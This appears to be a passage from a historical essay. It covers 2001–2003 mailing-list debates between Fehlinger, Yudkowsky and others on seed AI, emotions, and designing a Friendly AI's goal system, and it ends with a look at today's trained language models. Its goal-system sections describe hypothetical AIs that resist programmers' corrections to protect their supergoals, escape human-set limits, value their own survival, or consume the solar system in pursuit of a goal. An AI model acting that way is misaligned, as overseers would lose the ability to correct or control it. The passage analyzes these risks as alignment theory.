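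Fehlinger answered two days later, "By being told? No." He thought that a mind probably needed a body. He agreed that genes mattered, but counted them as experience too, accumulated over the history of the species. He quoted the philosopher W. V. O. Quine to show that shared words do not guarantee shared meanings. Quine imagined linguists compiling dictionaries of an unknown language. Two dictionaries could both fit everything the speakers say and still translate many sentences in incompatible ways.

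Finney's example is weaker than it looks, because most paralyzed people can see and hear. But Fehlinger had conflated two claims. Earlier in the same message, he had said that his first post was mainly meant to question whether statements in formal logic, linked by an inference engine, could be the internal basis of a mind. That doubt can be justified even if a mind can learn about the world from sentences, since it might do so without being made of them.

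### The five-level version

Yudkowsky kept working on the layers. In August 2001, he told SL4 in *Milestones for GISAI* (General Intelligence and Seed AI) that once the AI's parts worked separately, the next milestone was a single "choreographed" thought (Yudkowsky, 2001). The builders would plan in advance exactly how this thought would go, with nothing spontaneous or emergent. It was only a first test of the machinery, but it sounds much like the static design Fehlinger had objected to four months earlier.

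A year after the exchange, Yudkowsky (2002) presented the full reworking in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, a long paper that became a book chapter in 2007. He added a fifth level, deliberation, above code, modalities, concepts and thoughts. Deliberation consists of the sequences of thoughts a mind uses to explain, plan and design. The Physicist's Paradigm reappeared as "physics envy".

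The paper distinguishes more clearly between what programmers may write and what the AI must learn. Programmers can code the senses but should not code concepts, because even an expert's handmade concept of a butterfly would be poorer than one learned from many butterflies. If programmers supply any concepts to get the AI started, it should replace them as early as possible. Yudkowsky also warned that programming "inherently violates the levels of organization", because programmers turn their own finished thoughts into code and miss the processes that produced them. This warning is similar to Fehlinger's remark about code that one can sit down and write.

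He illustrated the danger with a team that wants a computer to add but does not know how addition works, so they store every sum separately. For two 32-bit numbers, the table needs 2³² × 2³² entries, or about 18 billion billion, whereas a processor that works on the individual bits needs only a few rules. The paper also allows for downward influence, from concepts to mental pictures. As evidence, Yudkowsky cited an estimate that in cats about a million nerve fibers run from a relay station in the brain to the visual cortex, and about ten million run back. This partly answers McCrone's point.

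Yudkowsky kept the idea of a codic cortex, a sense for code. He compared a human programmer to a blind painter and expected an AI with this sense to do better. The AI's understanding of itself would grow in stages. At first it could only tidy code without changing what the code did. Eventually it could connect its idea of intelligence, through observation of its own thinking, to its source code, and invent new mental processes. He stressed that self-improvement was "not a cheap way to achieve AI" and would bring benefits only once the AI already had some intelligence.

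Yudkowsky accepted that people might never design a general intelligence. But if they did, he thought it would be chauvinism to suppose that an AI of human ability could never learn to improve its own source code, since people would already have solved that design problem. This argument assumes that an AI's builders understand how it works.

### Trained networks that write code

The builders of today's leading models do not have that understanding. Training shapes the abilities of these networks, and researchers can interpret only parts of the result. Yudkowsky now says much the same. The online *Resources for Chapter 2* of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Nate Soares, carries the heading "Grown, Not Crafted" and explains that AIs are code running on computers but are unlike traditional handcrafted software. Fehlinger asked about a mind with no neural source code,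 and that description fits today's models well. But he was wrong to guess that AI would veer away from digital computers, and wrong to suspect that people who insisted on digital machines were wearing blinders.

Yudkowsky was also wrong about text. Language models acquired much of their knowledge from writing, a good deal of it from the Internet, the source he had questioned in CaTAI. Finney's guess that Cyc had the right idea but the wrong mechanism has held up better than anything else in the thread. The models' success also counts against Yudkowsky's complaint about single tricks. Although developers now add other kinds of training, one general method, training large networks to predict text, took the models much further than he expected any one method to go.

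AI systems are also helping to improve AI, as Yudkowsky hoped, but without a readable blueprint of themselves. Kahn (2026) reported in September, in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, that OpenAI had described using AI to speed up its own AI research. At the same time, the company's chief scientist warned that the acceleration was creating new dangers and called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. An AI that writes code can work on the ordinary programs that surround a model. Training then produces a better network, whose inner workings nobody wrote either.

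So an AI can contribute to a more capable successor without being able to read its own inner workings. Whether it can do so safely is a separate question, and by 2008 safety had become Yudkowsky's main reason for distrusting neural networks. He objected that their users have no idea how the networks reach decisions, while a Friendly AI would have to keep its goals exactly intact each time it rewrote itself.

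## Can friendliness be designed into a mind without human emotions?

Keeping an AI's goals intact helps only if they were good to begin with. In people, goals are mixed with emotions, and Fehlinger touched on this in a note at the end of his post of 12 April 2001.

### "Emotional weakness"

Fehlinger complained of a "burning desire" to get rid of human "emotional weakness" in both CaTAI and much science fiction about computers. He recalled Forbin, the scientist in *Colossus*, who wanted "an impartial, emotionless machine" and built one that took over the world. As evidence, he quoted CaTAI's promise of "freedom from human failings, and especially human politics". Yudkowsky wrote that a synthetic mind would have no political instincts, no bias in its own favor and no tendency to rationalize. It could therefore "run the course of human civilization" without the dead ends that politics causes.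 Fehlinger called this "profoundly out of sync" with recent thinking about human intelligence but did not elaborate.

The quotation does not quite support the charge, because it lists political and self-serving habits of thought and never mentions emotion. A fuller version of the passage in CFAI shows that Yudkowsky was thinking of scientific progress. In his account, a human genius makes one or two breakthroughs, gets stuck on a great idea and opposes anything newer until the next generation takes over. A mind that did not rationalize could keep making breakthroughs by itself. Someone could want such a mind without wanting to abolish emotion.

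The rest of Fehlinger's post has material for a better objection. He attached the note to a sentence where McCrone looked to human evolution for "the purposes for which brains are really designed". If human thought evolved to serve certain motives, they may be part of how it works, and nobody can assume it would work without them. In a small example of this, Edelman's robot stopped sorting blocks when the researchers cut its value circuits.

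In the post, Fehlinger said that words depend on shared experience. He had felt their limits most painfully when close relationships went wrong, because talking about the problem could not restore the lost understanding. He did not apply this idea to friendliness, but if he was right, a machine without human emotions might learn everything people say about kindness and still not know what they mean.

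### Yudkowsky's two answers

Yudkowsky replied the same evening that emotions "provide some powerful cognitive capabilities", but also pull human goals in directions that helped our ancestors. He thought plain reasoning could duplicate those capabilities without spoiling the design of the goal system. He wrote that "An emotionless human is stupid", but that an AI without emotions would be "simply a being that reasons and chooses in other ways".

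He thus agreed with Fehlinger about people but denied that the same must hold for a mind with a different design. He gave no argument for this in his message.

Yudkowsky gave his argument on 18 April. He wrote, "And now I can finally, FINALLY answer this," followed only by ten links into CFAI. Six led to its chapter on anthropomorphism, the habit of expecting human traits in things that are not human. He released version 1.0 of the book two months later, so its wording may differ from the text Fehlinger would have found through the links.

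The chapter begins with the example of a punch in the nose. Most people who are punched want to hit back, and their adrenaline flows before they have time to think. Yudkowsky imagined that a young AI would conclude only that it should not stand in the same place next time. To come up with the idea of retaliating, it would have to work out that the blow was deliberate, that the attacker was hostile to it in particular, and that hitting people changes how they behave later.

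People evolved an instinct to retaliate partly because their neurons are slow, firing about 200 times a second, which leaves little time for reasoning in a fight. A processor running at two billion steps a second has time to reason through each case. Yudkowsky guessed that an instinct would speed up the AI's response by 1 percent at most and would sometimes make the AI retaliate when that did harm. An AI whose goal was to help people would have no reason to give itself such an instinct, and he argued that one would not appear by accident.

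Yudkowsky treated selfishness the same way. Natural selection works mainly on individuals, so animals evolved goals centered on themselves. A designed mind would not have such goals unless someone added them. Yudkowsky expected that a young Friendly AI, if asked about its own welfare, would answer, "The welfare of what?" He also warned against adding self-interest. Other instincts limit human selfishness, but an AI with self-interest as its only goal would be selfish in the way a bacterium is. This warning comes close to Fehlinger's view, since it implies that human motives work properly only in combination.

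To explain self-serving beliefs, Yudkowsky described four equally able people who want to be chief of a tribe. One admits to wanting the perks and gets no support. Another expects to do about as well as anyone else, which is a weak campaign promise. A third falsely claims to be the best, but the others are good at spotting lies. The fourth sincerely but wrongly believes he is the best, which gives him the advantage. Over many generations, such contests favor people who deceive themselves. Yudkowsky wrote that an AI without this history would be as likely to slant its beliefs in favor of some tadpole as in its own favor. He granted that a malfunction inside the AI was somewhat more likely to focus on part of the AI than on a tadpole.

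The section on pain comes closest to Fehlinger's objection, because it deals with how feelings are useful. Pain warns of damage, grabs attention and makes people less likely to repeat a mistake. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that gets distracted while crossing a room and slips on a banana peel. It could work out what had distracted it and give that process a lower priority in future. If it had broken a toe, it could decide to walk carefully, because a worse break would hinder its later plans.

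An AI has to be fairly intelligent already to reason like this. For simpler systems, Yudkowsky relied on probability. Suppose an AI wants a loud noise and notices that flashes of lightning come before thunder. It also knows that its monitor can brighten the room, so it has a reason to try flashing the monitor. If no thunder follows, it should become less confident that flashes bring thunder, and less inclined to try again. No pain is involved, but the goal of a loud noise guides the learning, much as values did in Edelman's robots.

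Most of the chapter refutes the idea that AIs would turn vengeful or vain by themselves, but Fehlinger never predicted that. He doubted that a mind could be intelligent without the human traits Yudkowsky hoped to leave out. The pages on pain answer that doubt in principle, but in 2001 Yudkowsky had no machine that could show reasoning was enough without those traits.

### Supergoals and subgoals

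In CFAI, friendliness comes from the goal system. An AI wants a supergoal for its own sake, and a subgoal only because it predicts that the subgoal will help achieve a supergoal. Yudkowsky gave the example of a mind that wants a wet sponge. If it believes that fire makes sponges wet, it will set the sponge on fire. When it learns better, it will use water, but its supergoal will stay the same.

Yudkowsky also gave a numerical example, in which taking an action scores 23.75 and not taking it scores 8.94, so the action is worth the difference, 14.81. Any event with an 83 percent chance of leading to that action is worth 0.83 × 14.81, or 12.29. If the action's value drops to 10.06, the event's value drops to 8.35. He wanted to show that a subgoal has no value of its own and so cannot outweigh the supergoal. He did not think that such precision would make a mind more intelligent.

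Yudkowsky wanted friendliness to be the AI's only supergoal. An AI that solved a mathematical problem for someone would do it because helping people is friendly. If the programmers made the solution itself the supergoal, the AI might convert the whole solar system into computers to find it, and kill the person who had asked.

### Correcting a mistaken supergoal

Programmers can also get the supergoal wrong, and an AI that is certain of its goals has a reason to resist correction. If it has three supergoals and the programmers try to delete one, the AI predicts that its future self would pursue only two of its three current goals, so it blocks the change.

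Yudkowsky's remedy was "external reference semantics". The AI treats its description of friendliness as a hypothesis about something outside itself, so the description may be wrong. If a plan has a 90 percent chance of fitting the description, and the description has a 90 percent chance of being right, then by Yudkowsky's calculation the plan has an 81 percent chance of being friendly. The remaining doubt gives the AI a reason to seek better information, which the programmers can supply.

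As an illustration, suppose the programmers have told an AI that being friendly means keeping people away from all danger. The AI is 90 percent sure that this is right. It proposes to confiscate every mountaineer's ropes, and the programmers hastily type that the rule is unfriendly. With the probabilities Yudkowsky used in CFAI, the AI can picture 100,000 possible worlds:

| | Programmers call the rule friendly | Programmers call it unfriendly | Programmers say nothing | Total |
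|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rule is friendly | 72,000 | 9 | 17,991 | 90,000 |
| The rule is unfriendly | 100 | 9,000 | 900 | 10,000 |

The programmers have called the rule unfriendly, which happens in 9,009 of these worlds, and the rule is unfriendly in 9,000 of those, or 99.9 percent. So a single typed sentence has cut the AI's confidence in the rule from 90 percent to 0.1 percent. The AI has no reason to defend the rule, which was only its best guess about what friendliness required.

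The result depends heavily on the 9 in the table, which is based on the assumption that the programmers would almost never object to a rule that was really friendly. If the AI expected them to object to such a rule 1 percent of the time, the 9 would become 900, and the same objection would leave it only 91 percent sure that the rule was wrong. Yudkowsky admitted that this was circular, because a young AI would get its trust in the programmers from the programmers themselves. He therefore insisted that they be honest, since an AI that caught them in a deliberate lie might have to doubt nearly everything they had taught it.

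He also saw the danger in defining friendliness as whatever satisfies the programmers. In one of CFAI's comic dialogues, an AI with that goal offers to rewire its programmer's brain for maximum satisfaction.

### Shapers

A Friendly AI would meet cases that nobody had discussed with it, so Yudkowsky wanted it to learn the causes behind people's moral judgments, which he called shapers. In his example, most people would immediately reject a proposal that the wishes of people whose last names end in "p" should count for half as much as anyone else's. One shaper behind their reaction is a belief in equality. A deeper shaper behind that belief is the habit of demanding a special reason for special treatment. An AI that had learned both could reject the same proposal about the letter "q" without help.

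The AI could also correct its programmers' reasoning. Perhaps they made the rule about danger because they valued human life and wrongly believed that mountaineers did not understand the risks. The AI could keep valuing human life, replace the false belief and arrive at a better rule.

This design answers part of Fehlinger's complaint, because the AI has a motive and is not the cold machine that Forbin wanted. Yudkowsky disliked that picture too, and in CFAI he listed AIs that behave like "emotionally repressed humans" among film clichés.

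But the shapers come from human minds, where feelings are hard to separate from principles. Yudkowsky wrote that if the programmers got "a horrible sinking sensation in the bottom of their stomachs", the AI should understand that something had gone badly wrong. An AI without human emotions would need to understand them very well. Fehlinger's view of language suggests that it could not, because understanding depends on shared experience. Yudkowsky assumed that enough intelligence and evidence could make up for the lack of shared experience. Neither man argued the point directly. Yudkowsky did concede that an AI might still be bad at using shapers when it first became able to improve itself very quickly.

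### The design on the mailing lists

Other readers worried more about whether friendly goals would last. In February 2002, Yudkowsky complained on the Extropians list that people were asking the same questions as in 1999, and that nobody was distinguishing supergoals from subgoals. Eugene Leitl answered that he found friendliness "a mythical property". John K Clark thought the hierarchy of goals would not matter unless the AI felt that its own existence was "intrinsically more desirable" than oblivion. Yudkowsky questioned the word "intrinsically". In his design, the AI would value its survival as a way of helping people.

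Zero Powers, who had started the thread, replied that the distinction did not solve the problem. He expected a curious, intelligent and self-aware AI to escape any limits people set, as people had escaped the limits set by their genes. The desire for sex evolved because it led to children, but people now have sex without having children. Yudkowsky answered that evolution lost control because it had instructed people without "telling us why". A Friendly AI would know the reasons for its goals, and it would understand a programmer who said "Oops". He admitted that nobody could understand a mind far beyond the human level, and said that people could at most establish whether the AI was as good as a human when it began to advance.

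His answer about evolution is weaker than it looks. Biologists know why people evolved a desire for sex, but they still use contraception. An AI could understand its programmers' reasons just as well without caring about them, so the programmers would still have to design it to care.

Goertzel had supplied a blurb for CFAI that called it "the most intelligent writing about AI that I've read in many years". But in May 2002 he warned SL4 that people's intuitions about the stability of complex systems, such as the weather, were usually wrong. He thought the real study of goal systems would begin only when researchers could experiment on AIs about as intelligent as chimpanzees. Yudkowsky objected that a Friendly AI would be a mind making choices. If an observer saw only a complicated system and not "a mind that understands philosophy", he wrote, its builders would have failed completely. Goertzel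 had the better argument, because a mind can also be a complicated system, and describing a successful Friendly AI does not show that a given design would produce one.

*Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (Hibbard 2003) was the most systematic criticism. It faulted the Singularity Institute (SIAI) for neglecting politics and for leaving words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" without rigorous definitions. CFAI's full definition of friendliness required the AI to analyze what most human minds have in common, which only a superintelligence could do. Until then, the programmers would choose its values, and Hibbard expected those programmers to serve the wealthy organizations that employed them. He also argued that intelligence needed a foundation of sensory experience and learning from rewards, not just reasoning about probabilities. This complaint resembles Fehlinger's, since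 both men thought that reasoning had to grow out of something more basic.

Yudkowsky replied the next day. He rejected the complaint about learning and said learning from rewards follows from reasoning about probabilities, not the other way round. On politics, he thought the real danger was that someone would get the definitions wrong by accident. He also thought anyone able to build a Friendly AI could find a fair way to choose its values.

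Yudkowsky conceded the point about definitions, writing that "CFAI is confessedly incomplete" less than two years after releasing version 1.0. He said a finished theory would have to describe everything in terms of physical things, information reaching the AI's senses and computations it knew how to perform. He agreed that his lack of such a theory was "alarming" and that the theory also needed to specify how to teach the AI. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* followed a year later.

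### Values from training

Developers now instill values in language models mainly by training them, without writing out a supergoal. In CFAI, Yudkowsky included among the optimistic assumptions for Friendly AI that training has lasting effects and that the AI is a neural network that cannot inspect itself. Such an AI would lack the skill to rewrite its goals, and its programmers could change it without giving it reasons.

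Some developers give reasons anyway. The company Anthropic has published a long statement of how its language model Claude should act and why, and uses it in training.

This fits Yudkowsky's idea that an AI should learn the causes of moral judgments as well as the judgments themselves. But Claude learned from an enormous amount of human writing, much of it about what people feel, so this does not show that a mind can be friendly without human emotions.
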